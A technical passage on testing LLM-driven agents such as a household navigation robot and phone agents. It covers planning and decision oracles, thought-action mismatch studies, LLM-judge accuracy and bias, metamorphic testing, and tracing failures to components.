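| Plan | Mirror in the west bedroom | Mirror in the east bedroom | Average |
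|---|---|---|---|
| Try the west bedroom first | 4 m | 18 m | 11 m |
| Try the east bedroom first | 24 m | 10 m | 17 m |

If both bedrooms are equally likely to contain the mirror, the robot should try the west one first. If the mirror is actually in the east bedroom, CanTest's route expert, which has the whole map, plans a route straight there. With a point every 2 m and a threshold of 3 m, the robot's planned route to the west bedroom has an nDTW of only 0.14, so the oracle would treat a good plan as a serious error.

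Correcting the plan would not reveal the mistake. If the robot ran out of steps after searching the wrong bedroom, replacing its plan with the expert's would make the run succeed by giving the robot information that it had no way to obtain. CanTest could then wrongly attribute the failure to planning.

The formal study avoids this problem because its agents can learn the full state before they act. Some of Sun and colleagues' cases are closer to the robot's situation. In these, the model is given a recorded run up to some point and has to plan the next one to three steps, so the judge can assess those steps given what had happened by then. However, the benchmark doesn't include probabilities, such as the chance that the mirror is in each bedroom.

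To check a plan against the robot's knowledge, the tester can do the following at each step where the robot makes a new plan:

1. Build a map from the log that contains only what the robot has seen so far, and mark everything else as unknown. The instruction and any general facts that the robot was given also belong to its knowledge.
2. Consider which arrangements of the building are consistent with that map. In the example there are two, one for each possible location of the mirror.
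3. Reject the plan if it would fail in all of them. A route through a wall that the robot has already seen is an error no matter where the mirror is.
4. If the plan would work in at least some of them, compare its average cost with that of the best plan an expert can find using the same limited map. Accept it if the difference is small.
5. Check the plan against the full map as well, and record this result separately.

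When no expert with a full map is available, Chen and colleagues suggest finding the shortest path on a reconstructed map as a similar substitute.

The fourth step needs an estimate of how likely each arrangement is, which the tester may not have. Without one, the third step still catches plans that contradict the evidence. The tester also has to allow plans with alternatives, such as "try the west bedroom, and if the mirror isn't there, go east". A program written for a single fixed route would reject such a plan or read only half of it.

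| Plan | Check against knowledge | Check against the world |
|---|---|---|
| Try the nearer bedroom first, but the mirror is in the other one | Accepts | Rejects |
| Return to a bedroom that the robot has already searched completely | Rejects | Rejects |
| Use a door that the robot last saw locked, but someone has since unlocked it | Rejects | Accepts |

A robot might see that a door is locked, forget this, and then plan a route through the door. The plan contradicts what the robot saw but is consistent with what it remembers. A check against the planner's input would accept the plan, because the error is in the robot's memory.

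## Checking the choice of action

Even with a good plan, a robot can choose the wrong next action. The table lists four tests of an action, each of which generally requires more from the tester than the one before.

| Test | The action passes if | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | The environment allows it in the current state | The rules, or the environment itself |
| Plan-consistent | It agrees with the agent's plan or stated reasoning | A record of the plan or reasoning |
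| Acceptable | It is one of the actions that a competent agent might take | A list of those actions for this state |
| Value-based | It leaves the task as achievable as the best alternative would | A way to continue the run from this state many times |

An action that passes a more demanding test can still fail an easier one. For example, if the robot's plan leads to the wrong room, the best action does not follow the plan.

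The household robot has only four actions, so a program can easily check whether its choice is permitted. Agents that use tools can break more rules. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search the web and write reports. A program can detect a malformed tool call or a call to a tool that doesn't exist. But a well-formed call can still misuse a tool, for instance by sending a web address to a text search engine. To find such cases, Yu and colleagues extract each call and the reasoning behind it, and an LLM judge compares the two.

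### CanTest's decision oracle

CanTest tests only for consistency with the plan. Its error score at step t is:

ε = 1 − s(D_t, D_t^plan)

Here D_t is the robot's action, D_t^plan is the action that its plan from step t − 1 specified for step t, and s is 1 if they are the same and 0 if not. Chen and colleagues write s with the bars that usually denote a distance, but the formula only works if the bars mean similarity, because identical actions have a distance of 0 and would get an error of 1.

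Suppose the robot is at the end of the hallway and the bedroom with the mirror is on the left. The table shows the oracle's verdicts on a good plan and a bad plan.

| Plan | Robot's action | Oracle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn Left (good) | Turn Left (follows the plan) | Accepts | On course |
| Turn Left (good) | Turn Right (abandons it) | Rejects | Wrong room |
| Turn Right (bad) | Turn Right (follows the plan) | Accepts | Wrong room |
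| Turn Right (bad) | Turn Left (abandons it) | Rejects | On course |

When the plan is bad, the oracle rejects an action that helps the robot and accepts one that doesn't. Suppose the robot planned a right turn when it could not yet see into the bedroom. If it then sees the mirror through the open door and turns left, it has made good use of a new observation, but the oracle reports an error. If it turns right anyway, the oracle accepts the action. The planning oracle may still reject the route, but nothing records that the decision component ignored the new observation.

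One cause of false alarms is that the oracle compares the action with the plan from the previous step. If the planner revises the route at step t and the decision component follows the new route, the oracle can report a decision error. Comparing the action with the latest plan that the decision component received would avoid this.

Restoring the planned action repaired 95% to 97% of the failures that CanTest attributed to the decision component, the highest rate for any component. CanTest attributes a failure to a decision only if returning to the plan makes the run succeed, so the plan was good in most of these cases, and the high rate is not evidence that the oracle works when the plan is bad.

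### Mismatches between thought and action

Agents that operate phones often write a short thought before each action, which serves as a plan for that step. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, compared both the thought and the action with a recorded correct action. This gives four categories:

| | Action correct | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thought correct | Ideal | Execution gap |
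| Thought wrong | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

A thought counts as correct if it implies the recorded action. The model AgentCPM-GUI-8B infers the implied action from the thought, the screenshot and any earlier steps. Dong and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three datasets. The execution gap ranged from 2.3% to 21.8% of steps, and the reasoning gap from 2.1% to 10.6%.

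To check the labels, two people independently judged 1,800 thoughts, and Dong and colleagues kept the 1,431 on which both gave the same definite answer. The labelling model agreed with them on 77% to 94% of these, depending on the agent and dataset. Its overall error rate of about 14% is larger than most of the gaps it was used to measure, even though the check left out the hardest cases.

The labelling model may also overstate the execution gap. Because it is given the screen, it can work out the right action even when the thought doesn't imply that action. The largest gap, 21.8%, was on the CAGUI dataset. When the labelling model was itself tested as an agent on that dataset, it chose the recorded action 91% of the time. For the agent with the largest gap, the labelling model mislabelled 21% of the checked thoughts.

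The measured rate of mismatches between an agent's conclusions and its actions also depends on how the tester extracts the conclusions. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) measured how often two models' actions contradicted their stated conclusions. When a program searched the free text for the conclusion, the rates were 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. When the models stated their decision in an explicit tag, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%, so most of the apparent mismatches came from the extraction method. A tag lets the tester check whether the action matches the final decision, but not whether that decision follows from the earlier reasoning.

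LLM judges can also label mismatches. In Bi, Gao and colleagues' *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a judge sorts them into four types: misusing a tool, omitting an action, substituting a different action and claiming progress that didn't happen. But the prompt also has the judge assess whether the action advances the task, so an action that faithfully carries out a bad step could count as a mismatch.

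*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) compared LLM judges with three people who graded 117 recorded runs. For adherence to the plan, agreement on the development set had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Average agreement across all the judges, on a similar scale, was 0.73 on the development set and 0.67 on the test set.

### Consistent but wrong

In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) judge separately whether the plan is correct, whether the action is valid and whether the action follows the plan. They argue that training should not push a valid action to follow an incorrect plan, the case CanTest's oracle gets wrong.

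The PACT paper compares four versions of a phone agent based on Qwen3.5-9B. The baseline learned only from whether its actions were right. The other three also learned to prefer the recorded action over their own wrong one, either after most kinds of wrong action or only when the plan had been correct. One of these three, the full PACT method, also avoids penalising a correct plan for the wrong action that followed it. The table shows how often each version's actions matched its plans on recorded phone tasks, and how often it completed the 116 live tasks of AndroidWorld.

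| Training | Actions consistent with plan | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.7% | 60.3% |
| Corrects wrong actions | 80.0% | 61.2% |
| Corrects them only if the plan was right | 86.4% | 62.9% |
| Full PACT | 89.7% | 69.0% |

PACT improved both measures, but consistency fell in the second version while task completion rose by one task. Cai and colleagues also examined 24 difficult states in which the last two versions both followed their own plans. The plan and action were both correct in only 12 of these states for one version and 16 for the other. A consistency score can therefore help locate an error, but it is a poor substitute for checking the action.

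### One recorded action or several

Many tests accept only the action that a person took in a recorded run. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026), for example, compares each predicted action with one reference action. But someone booking a flight might press a search button, type a destination or open a list of suggested trips. If the recording contains only the first, the oracle rejects the other two.

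These false alarms add up over a task. Suppose an agent always acts correctly but chooses the recorded option only 90% of the time. If every step has to match, it will pass an eight-step task only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

Im and colleagues found an average of 2.95 valid actions per step in MobiBench. They ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 on 105 AndroidWorld tasks and measured its success in four ways. The last column covers the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens.

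| Method | All tasks | Crowded screens |
|---|---|---|
| One recorded action per step | 16.2% | 29.2% |
| Set of acceptable actions per step | 34.0% | 47.9% |
| Check of the app's state | 30.6% | 14.6% |
| Human judges | 32.3% | 17.4% |

Accepting only the recorded action halved the agent's apparent success rate. Checking against the sets of acceptable actions gave an overall success rate close to the human judges', but greatly overestimated success on crowded screens. Im and colleagues report 94.7% agreement with the human judges, but this figure appears to come from comparing only the two overall success rates, so it could be high even if the two methods passed different tasks.

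They attribute the overestimate to how the test continues after each action. After any acceptable action, the agent sees the next screen of the recorded run, even if its own action would have led elsewhere. The test therefore puts an agent that chooses a longer route back on the recorded one, which is usually short. The test also can't measure whether an agent would recover from a mistake.

*ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, merges several people's recordings into a graph with screens as nodes and actions as links. An agent can finish by a different route as long as every step appears in the recordings. *OpenCUA* (2025) lists several valid actions per step for desktop tasks and reports that its scores correlate strongly with results from live tests.

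### Checking the resulting state

Testers can avoid listing acceptable actions by checking what the agent's actions achieved. After a phone task, a program might check that the calendar contains the requested event. For an agent that books flights through tools, the program could compare the booking database with its expected contents. These state checks accept any route to the right result. In Im and colleagues' comparison, the state check's results were close to the human judges' on both sets of tasks.

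State checks take a lot of work to write. Im and colleagues counted 17,458 lines of code for AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, or about 150 lines per task. An app update can also invalidate a check. The live tests took about five times as long as tests that used recorded screens.

A state check also has to cover unwanted changes. If it tests only for the requested flight, it will pass an agent that booked a second one by mistake. When a run fails, the final state may not show which action was wrong. Testers can apply the same kind of check after a single action, as Yuan and colleagues did when they judged clicks by their effects. But many useful actions, such as opening a menu, don't change stored data.

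### Estimating an action's value

The value of an action is the probability that the run will succeed if the agent takes it and then continues. In symbols:

Q(s, a) = P(success | take action a in state s, then continue)

In a simulator, the tester can estimate this value by repeating the following steps:

1. Restore the state, including the agent's memory and the number of steps left.
2. Make the agent take action a.
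3. Let the agent continue to the end of the run, and record whether it succeeds.

If k of n continuations succeed, the estimated probability of success is p = k/n, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two actions' estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table compares two turns at the end of the hallway, using made-up numbers.

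| Continuations per action | Success after Turn Left | Success after Turn Right | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 (80%) | 11 (55%) | 25 points | −3 to 53 points |
| 100 | 80 (80%) | 55 (55%) | 25 points | 12 to 38 points |

With 20 continuations, the apparent advantage of turning left could be due to chance. With 100 it is fairly clear, though its size is still uncertain. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

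The method therefore requires a lot of computation. The Stop action ends the run, so it needs no continuations, but testing the other three actions 100 times at every step of a 30-step run would take 9,000 continuations. Testers can use the method only for disputed steps, such as those where the agent abandoned its plan. They should also accept actions that come within a chosen margin of the best estimate, since the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

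The result depends on who continues the run. If the agent continues and usually fails to recognise the mirror, every turn will have a low value. If an expert with a full map continues, the result shows whether the task is still achievable. But, as with plans, this may undervalue a sensible choice because the expert knows more than the agent did.

An approach that takes less work is to check whether the action makes progress toward the next milestone. In *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide tasks into milestones. For example, the milestones for cleaning a plate and putting it on the countertop are collecting, cleaning and placing the plate. They label errors such as a repeated action, an unmet precondition or a failure to act when the conditions were right.

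These labels are hard to predict before the agent acts. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, LLMs given no examples chose the right label 16% to 34% of the time, compared with 64% to 70% for a detector trained on past runs. The LLMs were older models, such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better.

### When the choice is random

An agent may choose differently each time it reaches the same state. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs by four models and found that they took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions on identical inputs. Models were 82% to 87% accurate on tasks where they took at most two different sequences, but only 41% to 65% accurate where they took four or more. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but models were still wrong 13% to 18% of the time on the tasks where they were most consistent.

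A single sample can also mislead. Cai and colleagues selected 23 states in which their baseline agent had stated a valid plan but then opened an app instead of following it. When the agent chose again with the same screen and reasoning, it repeated the recorded action in 13 of the 23 states.

The tester should restore the same state many times and judge the agent by how often it chooses each action. If the agent normally reasons before acting, it should reason afresh each time, because reusing the old reasoning could hide much of the variation in its choices.

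Suppose the robot turns left in 45 of 50 samples and right in the other five. With the success rates from the example above, its expected success rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 55% = 77.5%, only 2.5 percentage points lower than if it always turned left. If both turns had the same success rate, the variation would not reduce expected success.

An average can hide rare but serious errors, such as deleting the wrong file. If an agent makes no such error in 50 samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). Even a 2% chance at each step would give a 45% chance of at least one such error in a run of 30 steps.

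## Judging free text and outputs with no reference answer

Perception and memory mostly produce descriptions, so their oracles must check whether a description means the same as the reference output. Testers often use a model for this check, but the model makes mistakes. When there is no reference output, testers can compare several runs with each other.

### Ways to compare two descriptions

The simplest method is normalised matching. A program converts both texts to a standard form, for instance by removing capitals and plural endings and replacing synonyms from a list, and then checks whether they are identical. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time for the same texts, but the tester has to foresee every harmless difference. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a data-analysis benchmark in which an agent rounded an average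 price to 400.75. The benchmark rejected this correct answer because the reference output had the unrounded value, 400.7475035663338.

Comparing texts by their embeddings requires no synonym list. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings, such as "sofa" and "couch", get similar lists. But "the door is open" and "the door is closed" often get similar lists too, because they are about the same thing. This makes embeddings risky for checking memory records, where one word can reverse the meaning.

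An entailment model classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two descriptions mean the same if each follows from the other. In memory tests, checking each direction separately distinguishes unsupported claims from omissions. A claim in the memory record is unsupported if it doesn't follow from the log, and a required fact is omitted if it doesn't follow from the record.

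LLMs can also make this kind of decision, but different LLMs make some of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine of them on about 1,000 pairs of texts, and all nine were wrong on 51 pairs. About half of these shared mistakes were reports of a contradiction where there was none, which would be false alarms in a memory oracle.

The most flexible method is an LLM judge with a rubric, a written set of scoring rules. Testers can specify in the rubric which differences matter for the task, such as whether a desk counts as a table. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified pairs of texts from reviews of scientific papers as similar or dissimilar. It was correct on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Exact matches need no interpretation, so testers can use the judge only for cases that a program can't settle.

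### CanTest's anchor scores

The rubric for label distance in CanTest's perception score gives examples of what belongs at fixed points on the scale, called anchor scores.

| Distance | Meaning | Examples in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Same meaning | "sofa" and "couch" |
| 0.01 | Same object, minor difference in wording | "dining table" and "table"; "wooden chair" and "chair" |
| 0.30 | Same broad category, but the difference could matter | "desk" and "table"; "armchair" and "chair" |
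| 0.60 | Related but different categories | "cabinet" and "refrigerator"; "lamp" and "ceiling light" |
| 0.90 | Unrelated categories | "bed" and "microwave" |
| 1.00 | Contradiction | "door" and "window" |

Anchors give the judge something to compare a new pair with, which should make its scores more consistent. But the judge's prompt gives "table" and "dining table" a distance of 0.01 in its rules and 0.10 in a worked example at the end. The 0.10 fits the spacing of the other anchors better, so 0.01 may be a typo.

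The memory prompt has a similar problem. Its rules give a fully consistent record a score of 1.00. In the worked example, the robot remembers going from the kitchen to the living room and seeing a sofa. All of this is in the history, but the score is 0.90.

Some of the anchors are also arbitrary. "Armchair" and "wooden chair" both add one detail to "chair", yet their distances from it are 0.30 and 0.01. CanTest then averages the distances, which treats them as measured quantities. Labelling three desks as tables adds as much to the total as labelling one bed as a microwave, and nothing in the rubric justifies that weighting. A tester could instead ask the judge only for a category, such as "same", "close" or "wrong", and let a program assign the numbers. The tester could then change the numbers without rerunning the judge.

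### From a score to a verdict

The oracle has to turn a component's score into a pass or a fail to identify an error. Chen and colleagues report no thresholds for perception, memory or planning, though they mention calibrating thresholds with human annotations as future work. Readers therefore cannot tell from the paper which of these components' outputs were counted as errors, and so as possible causes of a failure.

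To choose a threshold, the tester has people mark a sample of outputs as right or wrong, runs the judge on the same sample, and compares the results at different thresholds. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the oracle rejects at a given threshold, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. Low sensitivity means many misses, and low specificity means many false alarms. The table uses made-up results for 50 wrong and 150 correct perception labels.

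| Reject at a distance of | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or more | 49 of 50 (98%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| 0.20 or more | 46 of 50 (92%) | 141 of 150 (94%) |
| 0.50 or more | 35 of 50 (70%) | 149 of 150 (99%) |

Because the rule and the example in CanTest's prompt contradict each other, an oracle with the lowest cut-off would accept "table" for "dining table" if the judge followed the rule and reject it if the judge followed the example.

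The best cut-off depends on how the tester will use the result. A tester who reruns the agent to confirm each alarm can tolerate more false alarms than one who publishes the error rate without checking. The tester should measure the two rates on labelled cases that were not used to choose the cut-off, because the chosen cut-off partly fits chance features of the sample it was chosen on.

Each component needs its own pair of rates, because judging a label is a different task from judging a summary of 30 steps. Overall agreement with humans is a poor substitute for these rates. If 95% of an agent's outputs are correct, an oracle that accepts everything agrees with humans 95% of the time.

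### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 flags 30% of an agent's steps as errors. The true error rate is much lower. If e is the true rate, the judge flags 90% of the wrong steps and 20% of the correct ones:

0.30 = 0.9e + 0.2(1 − e)

Solving for e gives (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.70, or about 14%. The table shows what this means for 1,000 steps.

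| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 129 | 14 | 143 |
| Correct steps | 171 | 686 | 857 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Only 129 of the 300 flags (43%) are real errors. The correction improves the estimate of how many errors there are, but it doesn't show which flags are real errors.

The general formula is:

e = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

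Here the false-alarm rate is 1 − specificity. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on imperfect tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for LLM judges.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about both the judge and the agent. If the tester estimated the two rates in the example from 100 wrong and 100 correct steps, the paper's formula gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 23% for the true error rate, no matter how many more steps the judge assesses. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because most steps are correct. Labelling more correct steps would therefore narrow the interval much more than labelling more wrong ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind first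 and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance. If the sensitivity were 0.3 and the false-alarm rate still 0.2, the formula would divide by their difference, 0.1, so a change of one percentage point in the flag rate would move the estimate by ten percentage points.

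Testers also have to assume that the judge is as accurate on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. This matters most when they compare two agents. If the judge is equally accurate on both, its errors only shrink the difference between them, according to *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026). If it is less accurate on one, the ranking can reverse. Suppose agent A makes errors in 10% of steps and agent B in 14%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B. The judge then flags 36% of A's steps and 30% of B's, so A looks worse even though it makes fewer errors.

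*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* is a good example of how to report results. It gives the raw counts behind both of GPT-5.4's rates, along with corrected results whose intervals include the uncertainty in those rates. It also states that the correction assumes GPT-5.4 was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs it judged.

### False alarms add up over a run

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one check can be too high for a long run. An agent that takes 50 steps, with four checks at each step, faces 200 checks. If each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a flawless run will produce four false alarms on average. If the alarms are independent, the chance of none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. For a flawless run to have a 90% chance of raising no alarms, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%.

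The alarms are unlikely to be independent. If the judge wrongly rejects "couch" once, it will probably do so again while the couch stays in view. The average is still four, but the alarms bunch together, so more runs have none and some have many. Testers can count repeated alarms about the same object as one.

It is therefore safer for a tester to confirm a failed check another way before treating the run as faulty. Dobslaw and colleagues suggest combining the results of repeated runs in a way that depends on the requirement. A strict requirement, such as a data format, should pass only if every run meets it, while a softer one, such as politeness, can pass if most runs do. Requiring every run to pass suits exact checks by a program, because with a fallible judge each added run is another chance of a false alarm.

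### How well LLM judges assess agents' runs

Several studies from 2026 compared LLM judges with people who reviewed the same runs. In *Counsel*, three data scientists reviewed 1,131 steps that judges had flagged as errors in runs where agents handled retail customers or wrote data-analysis code. About a quarter of the flags (287) should not have been raised, and another quarter (289) marked a real error but explained it badly. The table gives the results for each judge.

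| Judge | Steps flagged | Real errors among them | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 362 | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 266 | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 216 | 13% |

Qwen3-235B had the smallest share of wrong flags but found the fewest errors. The reviewers looked only at flagged steps, so the number of errors that all three judges missed is unknown. The judges had a harder task than the reviewers, who could see how each run continued.

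In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided that gap by having people label every step of 305 long computer tasks, which were divided into 2,814 subgoals. The labels record which subgoal a step targets, whether that subgoal is feasible, and whether the step advances or completes it. The table compares the judge GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning effort, with a second person who labelled the steps independently. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers.

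| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Does the step target this subgoal? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising completed work but much worse at recognising when a subgoal couldn't be done. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases and the judge in 5.1%. Switching reasoning off raised the judge's rate to 9.7%. Planning models have a similar weakness with unsolvable tasks, so an LLM judge is a doubtful oracle for whether an agent should have stopped.

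In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 931 runs by phone agents. Six judging methods with five models were right about task success in 76% to 91% of runs. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs before discussing their differences, so the best judges may be close to the limit of what such labels can measure. A simple judge given 48 screenshots from the run matched or outperformed most of the elaborate methods.

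The two judges tended to make opposite mistakes. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of these 48 runs were successes that it rejected, often because it relied too much on the last screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that it accepted. Both are older models, but the contrast is a good reason to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

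Explicit criteria seem to help LLM judges. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge that checked phone agents against separate criteria agreed with humans on 95.7% of the criteria (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89). *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge a list of subgoals and reported a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the figure. The judge in *Agent Planning Benchmark* also did much better with a reference solution than without one.

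Agreement also depends on what the judge assesses. On the development set of *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, kappa was 0.86 for tool choice but 0.71 for plan quality.

### Preference for the judge's own family

LLM judges may favour outputs from their own model family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored agents that handled customer complaints. Once the scores were on a common scale, every judge gave its largest advantage to its own family, though GPT-5's preference was the weakest.

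*GAUGE* (2026) compared two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On a seven-point scale, the Claude judge gave higher scores than the GPT judge, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. With only two judges, this comparison can't show which one is biased. The judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the bias matters little for a ranking, but it matters more for a component oracle with a fixed threshold, because a shift in scores can turn a fail into a pass.

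The evidence that judges favor their own model family is mixed. Pisupati and colleagues found no significant sign that judges flagged fewer steps by agents from their own family, though they tested only two families. A preference can also be justified if the judge's own family produces better outputs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that separate justified preference from bias by using tasks with verifiable answers.

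The bias can affect descriptions of images too. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge images and text together, and all of them preferred their own outputs, with or without a reference answer. Testers can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different model family than the agent and measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each agent.

### Errors shared by judge and agent

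A judge from another family can still make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to mark the answers of others. When both models gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

An independent reference, such as the simulator's labels, protects against errors better than a second opinion does. Suppose the robot's vision model and the judge would both label a cabinet as a refrigerator. The judge can still reject "refrigerator" when the simulator's label is "cabinet", because it only has to distinguish the meanings of the two words.

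Adding more judges helps less than it might seem. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that mixing model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests, and testers still need some human labels.

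### Relations between runs

In metamorphic testing, the tester runs the agent, changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and runs the agent again. The expected link between the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation. The table gives one for each component of the household robot.

| Component | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Mirror the camera images | The same objects, with left and right exchanged |
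| Memory | Visit the same rooms in a different order | The same rooms in the record, in the new order |
| Planning | Reword the instruction ("go to the mirror" for "walk to the mirror") | A route of the same length to the same place |
| Decision | Mirror the whole scene, including the plan | Turn Left becomes Turn Right, while Move Forward and Stop stay the same |

When an output depends on history, the tester has to change the whole history consistently. If the camera shows a mirrored hallway but the robot's memory contains the original one, the inputs contradict each other and the relation no longer applies. The tester also has to swap the left and right camera images, and swap "left" and "right" wherever they appear in the instruction.

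An LLM's output varies even between identical runs, so the tester should first repeat the unchanged run several times. The tester can attribute a difference between the original and changed runs to the change only if it is larger than the differences among these repeats.

Researchers have used the method widely on language models. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a review that collected 191 relations for language tasks, and reports about 560,000 tests that applied 36 of them to three older LLMs. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the testing tool, points out that the inputs need no labels, so testers can use far more data. But a violation doesn't show where the fault is. It may be in the prompt or in the model, which developers can't debug like ordinary code.

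Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, applied the method to five models that control simulated robot arms. They started from 1,864 successful runs and made five changes to each:

- They replaced the verb in the instruction with a synonym, such as "grab" for "pick".
- They added an object that should not get in the way.
- They changed the brightness of the light.
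- They reversed the instruction, as in "Don't pick the apple".
- They moved the target object.

The first three changes should leave the arm's path nearly the same, and the last two should alter it. Valle and colleagues compared paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the largest gap between two points, one moving along each path, when their speeds are chosen to keep that gap as small as possible. They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m.

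With the middle threshold, 4,510 of the 9,320 changed runs (48%) violated their relation. This rate is a poor measure of how often the robots misbehaved, because the researchers had set that threshold at about the median distance in a preliminary analysis. The strict and lenient thresholds, set near the 20th and 80th percentiles, gave violation rates of 77% and 25%.

With the middle threshold, the relations flagged 59% of the runs that failed a check of task completion and 40% of those that passed, so they are a weak substitute for that check. Valle and colleagues argue that the two are complementary, because the relations also exposed collisions, unsteady movements and needless detours in runs that completed the task.

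Some violations may also be false alarms. Adding an object caused the most violations in most cases, but the researchers placed it only 0.1 m from the target. A robot that changes its path to avoid knocking it over may be behaving sensibly.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A relation tests only whether two outputs are consistent with each other, so an agent can satisfy it with two wrong answers. Suppose the robot always mistakes mirrors for windows. It reports a window on the left in the original image and on the right in the flipped one, as the relation requires. If it turns the wrong way in both scenes, its actions also satisfy the relation, even though it never reaches the mirror.

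In Valle and colleagues' experiment, 1,776 runs failed the task check without violating their relation at the middle threshold. An arm can stay within 0.2 m of a successful path and still miss the object. But in some of these runs the robot may have behaved correctly. If the task check still expected the robot to pick up the apple after the instruction "Don't pick the apple", a robot that obeyed would satisfy the relation but count as a failure.

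Using several relations makes it harder for a faulty component to pass them all, but none of the relations in the table would expose a robot that always calls mirrors windows. To catch that error, the tester needs at least a few images in which someone has labelled the mirror.

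## Tracing a failed run to one component

To find which error caused a failure, testers can correct one error, let the agent continue from that point and check whether it now succeeds. They can also have an LLM read the record of the run and name the cause, which takes far less computation but leaves the LLM's answer untested.

### CanTest's earliest-error rule

CanTest corrects one error at a time. Chen and colleagues define the procedure as follows:

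1. The oracles check the components at every step and list the errors. Each error is a pair (C, t), where C is the component and t the step.
2. CanTest takes one error and replaces the component's output with the reference output. Everything before step t stays as recorded.
3. The agent continues from there to the end of the run, choosing new actions as it goes.
4. If the run now succeeds, the error counts as failure-inducing. CanTest does this for every error on the list.
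5. CanTest attributes the failure to the failure-inducing error with the smallest t.

Suppose the household robot enters the bedroom, leaves without reaching the mirror, and stops in the wrong room. The table shows the errors in the run and what happens when CanTest corrects each one.

| Step | Component | Error | Run after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Perception | Labels a kitchen cabinet as a refrigerator | Fails |
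| 11 | Memory | Loses its record of the kitchen and hallway | Succeeds |
| 12 | Planning | Plans a route out of the bedroom | Succeeds |
| 15 | Decision | Turns right where the plan says left | Fails |

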